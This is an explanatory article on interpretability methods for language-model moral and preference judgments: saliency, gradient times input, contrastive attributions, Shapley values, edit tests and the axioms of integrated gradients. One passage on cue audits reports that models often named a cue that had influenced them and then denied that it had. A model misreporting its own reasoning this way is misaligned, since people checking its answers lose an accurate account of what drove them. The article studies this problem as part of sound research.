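# What gradient attributions can and cannot reveal about a language model's decision on a value-laden prompt

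## What is being explained when a model answers a value-laden prompt?

Gradient attribution explains a neural network's output by scoring the parts of its input. For a language model, it gives each word or word fragment in the prompt a number representing its contribution to the answer. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap, with stronger colour for higher scores. Engineers use the maps to debug odd predictions and look for bias. A value-laden prompt is one whose answer is a moral verdict, a preference or a trade-off between goods. With such prompts, readers may go further and take the coloured words to reveal the considerations behind the answer. A consideration here is a factor that works like a reason, such as harm or consent. It may bear on the answer and need not match any single word.

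The example throughout is the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". The meaning of a heatmap of this prompt depends first on which number the scores explain. Identifying that number requires a short account of how the model arrives at a next word.

### From tokens to a verdict

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of $d$ numbers learned in training. Each token position holds a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer adds to this vector through attention heads, which bring in information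 from the same position and earlier ones, and feed-forward blocks, which transform the vector at a single position.

By the last layer, the vector at "morally" can therefore carry information about theft, medicine and a child, although the word "morally" mentions none of them. The model predicts the next token from this one vector. Multiplying it by a matrix (the unembedding) yields a raw score, or logit, $z_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

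$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

An attribution method needs a single number to explain, and a probability distribution over a whole vocabulary is not one. For a two-way verdict the natural choice is the log-odds of one answer against the other:

$$f = \log P(\text{justified}) - \log P(\text{wrong}) = z_{\text{justified}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. It assumes that each answer is one token. If the vocabulary splits "justified" into pieces, its log-probability is a sum over the pieces. $f$ is positive when "justified" is more probable than "wrong" and negative when it is less probable.

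If a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "justified" and 0.10 to "wrong", the log-odds is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. It would also be 1.1 if the probabilities were 0.03 and 0.01, with nearly all the rest on continuations such as "complicated" or "acceptable". The log-odds target therefore measures how likely the two words are relative to each other, but not how likely the model is to produce either. Near-synonyms such as "acceptable" complicate it further because they compete with "justified" for the same probability. Anyone who explains the log-odds should also check the two answers' combined probability.

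### Gradients as scores

The gradient measures local sensitivity. For each of the $d$ numbers in a token's embedding $x_i$, a partial derivative gives the rate at which $f$ changes as that number increases and everything else stays fixed. These derivatives form a vector $\nabla_{x_i} f$ with $d$ entries. A heatmap shows only one number per token, so the vector must be reduced to a single number.

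Plain saliency takes its size:

$$S_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$$

Researchers measure the size of a gradient in various ways, the simplest of which is to add up the absolute values of its components. Saliency is never negative under any of these measures, so a saliency map can't show which way a word pushes the verdict. "Stealing" and "dying" could both have high saliency while pushing the verdict in opposite directions, and the map would look the same if they pushed it in the same direction.

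Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

$$G_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

This is a straight-line estimate of how much $f$ would drop if the token's embedding shrank to zero. It is exact if $f$ is linear, but a transformer is far from linear.

The two scores can disagree badly about the same token. Suppose its embedding has two entries, $(1,\ 0.3)$, and the gradient there is $(0.5,\ -2)$. Saliency, computed as the sum of the gradient's absolute values, is 2.5. Gradient times input is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. A saliency map would colour the token strongly, while a gradient-times-input map would leave it almost blank, even though both calculations are correct.

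Both scores can also miss a word that matters a great deal to the answer, because the gradient is near zero if the function has flattened out at the point where the derivative is taken. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give this saturation as the reason plain saliency can miss a feature that changes the prediction substantially. The best-known response is integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

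### Other ways of asking

Gradient methods are one of several families of methods for explaining a model's output. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace tokens and measure how much the output changes. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another, so it tests parts of the network, whereas gradient and perturbation methods score the prompt. Sparse-feature methods break an activation down into many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that individual directions correspond to something a person can name.

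The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to divide credit among tokens that interact. Suppose "dying" and "child" raise the log-odds by 1 when both are present and have no effect otherwise. Deleting either word lowers the log-odds by 1, so deletion assigns 2 units of credit for an effect of 1. The Shapley value instead adds the words one at a time and averages each word's contribution over every possible order. Whichever word is added second gets the full 1, so each averages one half.

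An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the tokens. That is 256 subsets if each of the eight words in the medicine prompt is one token, but Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. The calculation also requires choosing how to represent an absent word: as a gap, a blank token, an average embedding or another word. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on such assumptions, and that a heatmap published without stating them is incomplete.

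### "Justified", or "justified" rather than "wrong"?

Explaining why a model said "justified" is different from explaining why it said "justified" rather than "wrong". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) demonstrates the difference with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". When gradient times input was used to explain "barking" alone, "from" received the most weight. "From" requires a verb ending in "-ing", but that doesn't explain why GPT-2 chose "barking" over other such verbs. The weight moved to "dog" when the alternative was "crying", and "stop" became more prominent when the alternative was "walking".

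The change in the formula is small. In place of one token's output, the method differentiates the difference between the target's output and that of the alternative, which Yin and Neubig call the foil. For gradient times input the result is just one map minus the other:

$$G_i^{\text{contrast}} = \nabla_{x_i}\left(z_{\text{justified}} - z_{\text{wrong}}\right)\cdot x_i = G_i^{\text{justified}} - G_i^{\text{wrong}}$$

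Anything that raises both answers equally cancels out. In the medicine prompt, this probably applies to "morally", a cue word that signals the kind of judgment wanted without describing the case. It presumably makes both "justified" and "wrong" far more probable than "blue" or "Tuesday". A map of "justified" alone could correctly show "morally" as the most important word in the prompt for that target, but it would reveal almost nothing about why the model favored one verdict over the other.

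Log-probability does not escape the problem. Differentiating $\log P(\text{justified})$ gives

$$\nabla \log P(\text{justified}) = \nabla z_{\text{justified}} - \sum_v P(v)\,\nabla z_v$$

which compares "justified" with a probability-weighted average of the whole vocabulary, so grammar, topic and verdict all end up in one score. A raw logit is worse defined still. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a single logit has no absolute scale, while the difference between two logits does not change.

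Yin and Neubig tested contrastive and ordinary scores on pairs of sentences where a grammatical rule determines which word should matter. The contrastive scores identified that word more reliably than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random numbers. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students' accuracy was 61.4% with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. When GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, their accuracy with the contrastive version was 52%, barely better than chance. The gain is real but modest, and it comes from grammar, where a rule determines which word should matter, whereas moral prompts have no such independent answer to check the scores against.

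### When the answer is a letter

Many evaluations ask for a code, such as "A" for justified and "B" for wrong, instead of an open-ended answer. The target then becomes $z_A - z_B$, but models tend to favour some codes over others, whatever the codes stand for. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave llama-30B questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. The letter seemed to matter more than its position, since for gpt-3.5-turbo, taking the letters away removed most of the imbalance, while shuffling them among the positions removed little.

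The same problem appears in newer models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials in which ten frontier models answered questions about twenty moral dilemmas. Huang separately varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which answer came first and which label each answer carried. The form of the answer affected every configuration tested to some degree. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, switching between "approve" and "oppose" shifted its apparent stance by 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Huang attributed 0.70 of that shift to the word "no" and 0.21 to the order of the options. These effects were strongest on dilemmas where the model was close to a tie, which are the cases people most want explained.

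A heatmap of $z_A - z_B$ therefore explains a mixture, which can be idealised as $s + \ell$, where $s$ is the lean towards "justified" and $\ell$ is the pull of the letter A and its position. Swapping the two options gives $-s + \ell$, so half the difference between the two versions recovers $s$ and half their sum recovers $\ell$. Behavioural studies already commonly present both orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), for instance, has models choose the worse of two wrongs by number and shows each pair in both orders.

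Swapping does not catch every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, yet it had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the proposition, regardless of that answer's label or position. Huang's cleanest remedy was to let the model state its decision in free text and have a second model classify it. The results agreed well with separate graded ratings (median correlation 0.87). However, a free-text decision provides no obvious single number to take the gradient of.

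The medicine prompt uses ordinary words as answers instead of letters, but the model's preferences for particular words can still affect its choice. "Morally wrong" is a stock phrase in English, so part of any lean towards "wrong" may come from how common the phrase is and have nothing to do with the child.

### What a highlighted word could show

If the target is the log-odds and most of the map's colour is on "dying", a reader could interpret the map in at least three ways.

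On the modest reading, a high score means that the word affected the output number. The scores directly address only this reading, and even then a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the word's embedding, not of replacing the word with another. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes therefore tell students to check a high score by changing the word and rerunning the model.

A stronger reading is that the network used "dying" to compute an internal state that represents a consideration, such as urgent need. A token heatmap has no entry for urgent need, which might depend on "medicine" and "dying" together. The word "child" might contribute to representations of vulnerability, innocence and parental duty at once.

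The strongest reading is that the consideration was the model's reason for its verdict. Here, this means only that the model's representation of the need helped produce the verdict, and that the verdict would still depend on the need if the prompt were reworded. It does not imply that the model deliberated consciously.

Two hypothetical models show how much these readings differ. One has learned that pitiable words before "morally" tend to go with lenient verdicts. The other represents the fact that the theft would save a life. Both could produce a heatmap with "dying" and "child" in the deepest colour. If "for" is changed to "from", the prompt becomes "Stealing medicine from a dying child is morally". The first model still favours "justified" because the pitiable words remain, while the second switches to "wrong". The heatmap of the original prompt would not have revealed this difference.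 The second model's verdict also depends heavily on "for", a word nobody would list among the moral considerations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines a related question in 14 real models, separating moral content from normative judgment and from cue words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The lenient-words model would fool most readers because its heatmap looks right. Researchers use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how well it matches what drives the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that researchers should define and test faithfulness explicitly and separately from plausibility. It also argues that they should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a counterexample to perfect faithfulness can nearly always be found.

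Moral prompts make it especially hard to separate plausible explanations from faithful ones. Most readers already have a view of the medicine case and of which considerations matter, so a map that colours "dying" and "child" looks right to them and one that colours "is" looks broken, even though the second may be more accurate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because people use explanations to justify and persuade, among other things.

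*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most criteria but showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one of the standard tests of faithfulness. In separate experiments, token highlights that scored well on faithfulness did not reliably indicate how a model had used the context it was given.

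Tests of faithfulness also have problems. Comprehensiveness, the test in that trade-off, removes the highlighted words and checks whether the model's confidence in its answer falls. Sufficiency keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Sun notes that such interventions can produce inputs unlike anything the model normally sees. For example, keeping only "dying child" from the medicine prompt leaves the model with no moral question to answer.

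## Which words change a model's moral or preference answer when they are edited?

The most direct way to find out whether a word matters to a model's answer is to change the word and run the model again. If $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ the edited one and $f$ the log-odds, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = f(x') - f(x)$$

Suppose the medicine prompt gives log-odds of 1.1 in favour of "justified", and replacing "dying" with "sleepy" lowers them to −0.4. The edit has changed the log-odds by −1.5 and reversed the model's answer. Measuring this requires no theory of how the network works, so edits are the natural way to check a heatmap. A heatmap that did not highlight "dying" would omit a word the answer depends on.

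Edits that should not matter also change answers, sometimes by as much as relevant edits do. The most detailed measurements come from a choice between two flights, which has no moral content.

### Two flights and some invisible characters

Mohammadi (2026), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, audited four language models that stand in for human respondents in market research. In the main example, the model chooses between a five-hour flight for \$200 (Flight A) and a two-hour flight for \$350 (Flight B), and the prompt ends "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The models' weights are public, so Mohammadi could read the exact probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of sampling answers. Any change in these probabilities comes from the prompt rather than from chance.

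Inserting four invisible zero-width spaces raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding a fifth space brought it to exactly 0.500. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines lowered the same probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi calls this dependence on text that doesn't change the options "token noise". Repeating the same prompt cannot reveal it, because the probabilities don't change unless the text does.

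Looking only at probabilities can also hide an edit's effect. Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above one in a thousand, however many blank lines Mohammadi added, so its answer looked stable. But its log-odds ranged over 5.19 units. A change of about that size, from −12 to −7, raises the probability only from 0.000006 to 0.0009.

Mohammadi compared ten small wording edits with a \$150 change in the price of Flight A, which should matter to the answer. The edits included replacing "Flight" with "Option" and a comma with a semicolon. Mohammadi ran each model on all 2,048 combinations of these changes and calculated each change's Shapley value, a procedure Mohammadi calls the edit game. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten wording edits together had a larger effect than the price change in half of the sixteen versions of the flight question. For the two Gemma models,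 the price change had the larger effect in three quarters of the versions. This comparison slightly overstates the combined effect of the wording edits, because it adds up the sizes of the ten effects even where they point in opposite directions and would partly cancel.

### How much of the answer belongs to the prices?

A second analysis, the word game, divides the credit for a single prompt among its words. Mohammadi split the flight question into 49 pieces, mostly single words, keeping each price and each travel time as one piece. The game starts with underscores in place of the words, then restores the pieces one at a time in random order and records how the log-odds change at each step. A piece's credit is its average change over 1,000 orders. The attribute share is the fraction of all credit, ignoring sign, that goes to the two prices and two travel times.

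For Muse Glimmer, this share was 11.2%. The most influential part of the prompt was the "B." at the end of the answer instruction, which moved the log-odds towards B by an average of 1.30. Across the sixteen versions of the question, the median attribute share ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. The answer instruction alone accounted for a median of 40.1% of the credit in Muse Glimmer.

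In ten of the sixteen versions, one flight is better on at least one attribute and worse on neither. All four models chose the better flight every time, with a probability above 0.9, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model hardly uses the prices. The share of credit given to the prices and times also depends on how many pieces the prompt is divided into. With equal credit for all 49 pieces, the four prices and times would have received 8.2%. For Qwen, their median share was 19.1% when every word was a separate piece. It rose to 40.8% when Mohammadi grouped each price or time with its neighbouring words, and to 64.7% when all the other words became one piece. Changing the placeholder or output scale mattered less, giving medians between 16.4% and 24.6%.

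The word game divides up the difference between the model's response to the question and its response to a page of underscores. Much of that difference presumably comes from the words that turn the text into a choice between A and B. A word game on the medicine prompt might likewise give a lot of credit to "is morally", even if the verdict depends heavily on the child.

### Why deleting a word can give a different result

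Mohammadi reports two simpler numbers beside each Shapley value: the effect of adding a piece alone to the underscores, and the effect it has in the complete prompt, found by deleting it. These are the results for six pieces of Muse Glimmer's flight question, where positive numbers favour Flight A:

| Piece | Added alone | Shapley value | Effect in the complete prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "\$200" (A's price) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
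| "5 hours" (A's time) | 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "\$350" (B's price) | −0.25 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (B's time) | 0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.69 | 0.44 | −1.13 |
| "B." in the instruction | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |

Deleting a price or journey time has about as much effect as deleting "B." The effects also have the signs a traveller would expect. A's low price and B's high price favour A, while A's long journey and B's short one favour B. Their Shapley values are much smaller, and the one for B's price has the opposite sign.

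A Shapley value can differ from a deletion score because it averages over thousands of incomplete prompts. In many of them, "\$350" is surrounded by underscores and is not clearly the price of anything. Deletion measures a word's effect only in the original prompt.

An invented example shows how deletion and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose "medicine" and "dying" are the only words that can be removed from the medicine prompt. The log-odds are 0 with both words blank, 0 with "medicine" alone, −1 with "dying" alone (because a grim word on its own pushes the answer towards "wrong") and 1 with both. Deleting "dying" from the full prompt lowers the log-odds by 1. But its Shapley value is zero, the average of −1 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second. A chart of Shapley values would therefore show no effect for "dying", even though the answer depends on it.

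Deleting one word at a time fails when two words convey the same thing. If "medicine" and "dying" each convey the need well enough alone, deleting either one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Only deleting them together reveals their influence. The Shapley value handles this case better because it gives each word half the credit.

A sentence that receives little credit can also have a large effect on how the model responds to the rest of the prompt. When Mohammadi placed "You are a consumer" before the flight question, Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.562, although the sentence received about 1% of the credit.

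### A cue that works in one wording and backfires in another

Deleting or adding a word gives a clear result for one prompt, but the result may not hold when the prompt is reworded. Writing "costs only \$200" is a familiar way to make a price seem small, and in the original flight question it raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Four invisible characters produced the same rise.

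Mohammadi then inserted "only" into all 1,024 versions of the question that the ten wording edits can produce. The model became less likely to choose the cheaper flight in 429 versions, more likely in 347, and showed no change in 248. The average effect on the log-odds was −0.01. Changing "costs" to "is priced at" was enough to remove the effect. A researcher who tested a single wording could have accurately reported that the cue works, does nothing or backfires for that prompt.

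The effect of the price change was more stable. Raising Flight A's price lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. The effect shrank by about a quarter but remained strongly negative. This suggests that a claim that "dying" makes a model more lenient should be tested on many phrasings of the medicine case, and that the effect should have the same direction in most of them.

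### Moral verdicts that flip with the question

Moral answers are at least as sensitive to the form of the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chat version of Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

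In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. A second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". Most models tended to answer "no" whatever it meant, so their advice flipped with the wording, while people did not have this bias. Cheung and colleagues found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, and concluded that they probably come from training for chatbot use. Dolan reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases and the version without that training had neither.

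In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) examined the self-driving-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine experiment and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

Models may still have a stable stance to measure. Huang, whose experiments separated the effect of the word "no" from the effect of its position, also asked models to rate each course of action on numerical scales. Across 24 versions of the rating question, the typical spread in a model's stance was between 0.10 and 0.21, while the bias in yes-or-no answers reached 0.91 on the same scale. A model can therefore rate an action fairly consistently and still contradict itself when it has to answer yes or no.

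Huang fitted a simple formula that helps to explain when wording flips an answer. Let $\theta$ be the model's stance on a dilemma, $m$ the push from the wording and $s$ a measure of how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns log-odds into a probability, two opposite wordings give

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

If $m = s = 0.2$, a model with no lean either way ($\theta = 0$) gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 for the two wordings, so the verdict flips. A model with a firm stance ($\theta = 0.8$) gives 0.99 and 0.95. The wording pushes both models equally, but the second model's probability changes much less and its verdict stays the same. An unchanged verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the edited words, especially if the experimenter records only verdicts.

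### Unpleasant smells and third-person stories

Other experiments keep the question the same and change the text around the dilemma. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) assembled 60 short passages and pictures whose content was pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). They excluded extreme events such as a death in the family, which might reasonably excuse someone from a duty. They placed the passages before dilemmas from three collections and tested GPT-4.1 and three open models with three to four billion parameters.

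In dilemmas with no clearly right option, the passages moved the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by nearly 30 points on average. Most of that drop seems to come from adding any passage, since unpleasant passages did not lower the probability by more than 9 points compared with neutral ones in any model. The passage's mood mattered more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's behaviour. Unpleasant passages raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no passage and by 53 compared with a neutral one.

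Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 generally showed smaller effects than the small models, so the largest effects may be a poor guide to how current frontier systems behave.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, worked with longer and more natural texts: 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had one model rewrite each post in eleven ways and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decide who was at fault. They counted a flip whenever the verdict differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

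Small changes, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Additions meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", flipped 10.8%. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%, and third-person retellings flipped more verdicts than first-person ones.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the 7.5% as largely noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of unedited posts. Their figures for individual models are less clear. DeepSeek V3 was inconsistent on 13.4% of unedited posts and flipped on 8.2% of lightly edited ones, so the edits may have done nothing. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on only 3.9% and flipped on 7.3%, which suggests that even trivial edits had some effect on it.

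The flips after the point of view changed are too frequent to be chance, but the rewrites also removed the forum's own vocabulary, and the verdict prompts changed to suit the new format. Some of the 24.3% may therefore come from these other changes rather than from the new narrator.

How the experimenter asks for the verdict can matter as much as how the story is told. On 100 unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts. When the model had to give an explanation before its verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave no instructions and had another model classify the free-form advice, 55% changed, though two people who classified a sample of such answers agreed only 66% of the time.

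### When is sensitivity to wording information?

In this research, "noise" can mean either chance variation between runs of the same prompt, which an experimenter can measure by repeating the prompt, or a repeatable response to something that should not matter. Mohammadi's token noise is entirely the second kind, since the same invisible characters shift the probability by the same amount every time.

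A pair of opposite cues can show that an effect is more than chance. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked five model families which of two groups of people to save from death. They ran each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save [group]". Cues moved the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, while rerunning the questions without a cue moved them by 1.1.

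Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% backfired, moving the choice away from the group the cue favoured. Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models about a sample of their answers on this task and on a test of social bias. In 78% of the cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue and denied that it had affected the choice. Asking a model which words influenced its answer is therefore a poor substitute for editing those words.

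Whether a repeatable effect is appropriate depends on what the edit changed. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made edits that most people would consider relevant to a moral decision. In their opening example, which is close to the medicine prompt, a law-abiding person might refuse to smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but do it for their own child. Across 302 dilemmas, they spelled out the harm that breaking a rule would prevent, described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family, where the dilemma allowed it.

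Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on most models. The 132 people surveyed shifted too, but spelling out the consequences had the smallest effect on them, at 8 points, and replacing strangers with family had the largest, at 12.

Sauter and Schirmer averaged over three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions to reduce the influence of question format. This makes it more likely that the shifts reflect the content of the edits, but it cannot separate that content from its wording. A phrase such as "terrified screams" conveys how badly the victims are suffering, but it is also emotional language, and a model could respond to the suffering or to the language.

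Which details are relevant is partly a moral question. Under impartial moral theories, a stranger's child matters as much as one's own, so a utilitarian might call the shift towards family a bias, while others would call it ordinary parental duty. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their distractors. In one case, Qwen3 4B's written reasoning used an unpleasant story about a messy roommate as a clue to how the user would feel and act later. This is a sensible way to predict what someone might do, even though the story is a strange basis for deciding what is right.

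Comparison with people doesn't settle the matter either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* points out that human moral judgements also shift with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question, so a model that responds to framing as people do shares a human weakness.

Both interpretations seem reasonable for one of the Reddit posts. A man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models initially said that nobody was at fault. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. The edit didn't change anything about the tea, but a person who is sure of being right may be less considerate than one who asks, and the new sentence is some evidence that he is sure.

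### What an edit cannot show

Deleting a word from a moral prompt often changes the situation it describes. Without "dying", the medicine prompt is about stealing medicine for a child who may have only a cold, so it is sensible for a model to become less lenient. If it does, its verdict depends on either the severity of the illness or the word "dying" itself, but the deletion doesn't show which.

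Other deletions leave no coherent case to judge. Removing "for" gives "Stealing medicine a dying child is morally", which is ungrammatical, and removing "Stealing" leaves no offence. The model still produces log-odds for such fragments, but they may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary sentences. Mohammadi acknowledges this problem with the word game, whose prompts are full of underscores and therefore unlike normal text.

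Replacing a word keeps the sentence natural, but it can be unclear whether the meaning stays the same. Moral words have far fewer substitutes that keep the meaning than flight times do. "Taking" could replace "Stealing", for example, but taking something may be legal. Even in the flight question, Mohammadi decided against changing "do you prefer" to "would you choose" because readers could dispute whether the two mean the same thing.

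An edit can also show that a word affects the answer without showing how. Changing "dying" to "sleepy" could alter the verdict of both hypothetical models, the one that is lenient around pitiable words and the one that represents a life saved. Better-chosen edits can help tell them apart. "Stealing useless medicine for a dying child is morally" keeps every pitiable word but removes the benefit of the theft. "Stealing the pills that will keep a toddler alive is morally" keeps the benefit but drops "medicine", "dying" and "child". If, across many such pairs, the model is lenient only when the theft would help, it becomes hard to attribute its leniency to pitiable words.

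## What do the axioms of integrated gradients guarantee?

Editing a word measures its effect directly, but each edit takes another run of the model. Gradients score every token at once, but they miss a word's effect where the output has saturated. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

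This function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so saliency and gradient times input both assign $x$ an attribution of 0.

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over every point between 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of that distance and 0 over the second half, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the amount by which the output rose.

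### Adding up gradients along a line

Suppose the input $x$ consists of $n$ numbers, and $x'$ is a baseline, the reference input for the comparison. The straight line from one to the other passes through the points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at each point. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

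By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side gives one term for each input number, and that term is its IG score:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The second equation is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. In a language model, the scored numbers are embedding entries, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its $d$ entries, so the token scores have the same total. Gradient times input, which uses only the gradient at the end of the line, does not guarantee this total.

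Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. They advise developers to compare the two values and add points if the two differ. Passing this check shows that the approximation is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the baseline was sensible, since completeness holds for every baseline.

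The original proof of completeness assumed that the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which allows for the kinks in ReLU networks, but this assumption is too weak. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) give the Cantor staircase as a counterexample. It meets the condition and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions of bounded steepness that are differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks have bounded steepness, and a path is unlikely to run along a kink for any distance, so the correction changes little in practice.

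### Six axioms

Completeness is one of six axioms in the 2017 paper. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or an unnatural test input. In the table, $A_i(f)$ is the score of feature $i$ for the function $f$, with the input and baseline held fixed.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
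|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score | $x_j = x_j'$ for all $j \neq i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$ imply $A_i(f) \neq 0$ |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | $\partial f/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere implies $A_i(f) = 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | $f(z) = h(z)$ for all $z$ implies $A_i(f) = A_i(h)$ |
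| Linearity | A weighted sum of functions gets the weighted sum of their scores | $A_i(af + bh) = aA_i(f) + bA_i(h)$ |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | $\sum_i A_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal inputs and equal baselines get equal scores | If swapping $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$, then $x_i = x_j$ and $x_i' = x_j'$ imply $A_i(f) = A_j(f)$ |

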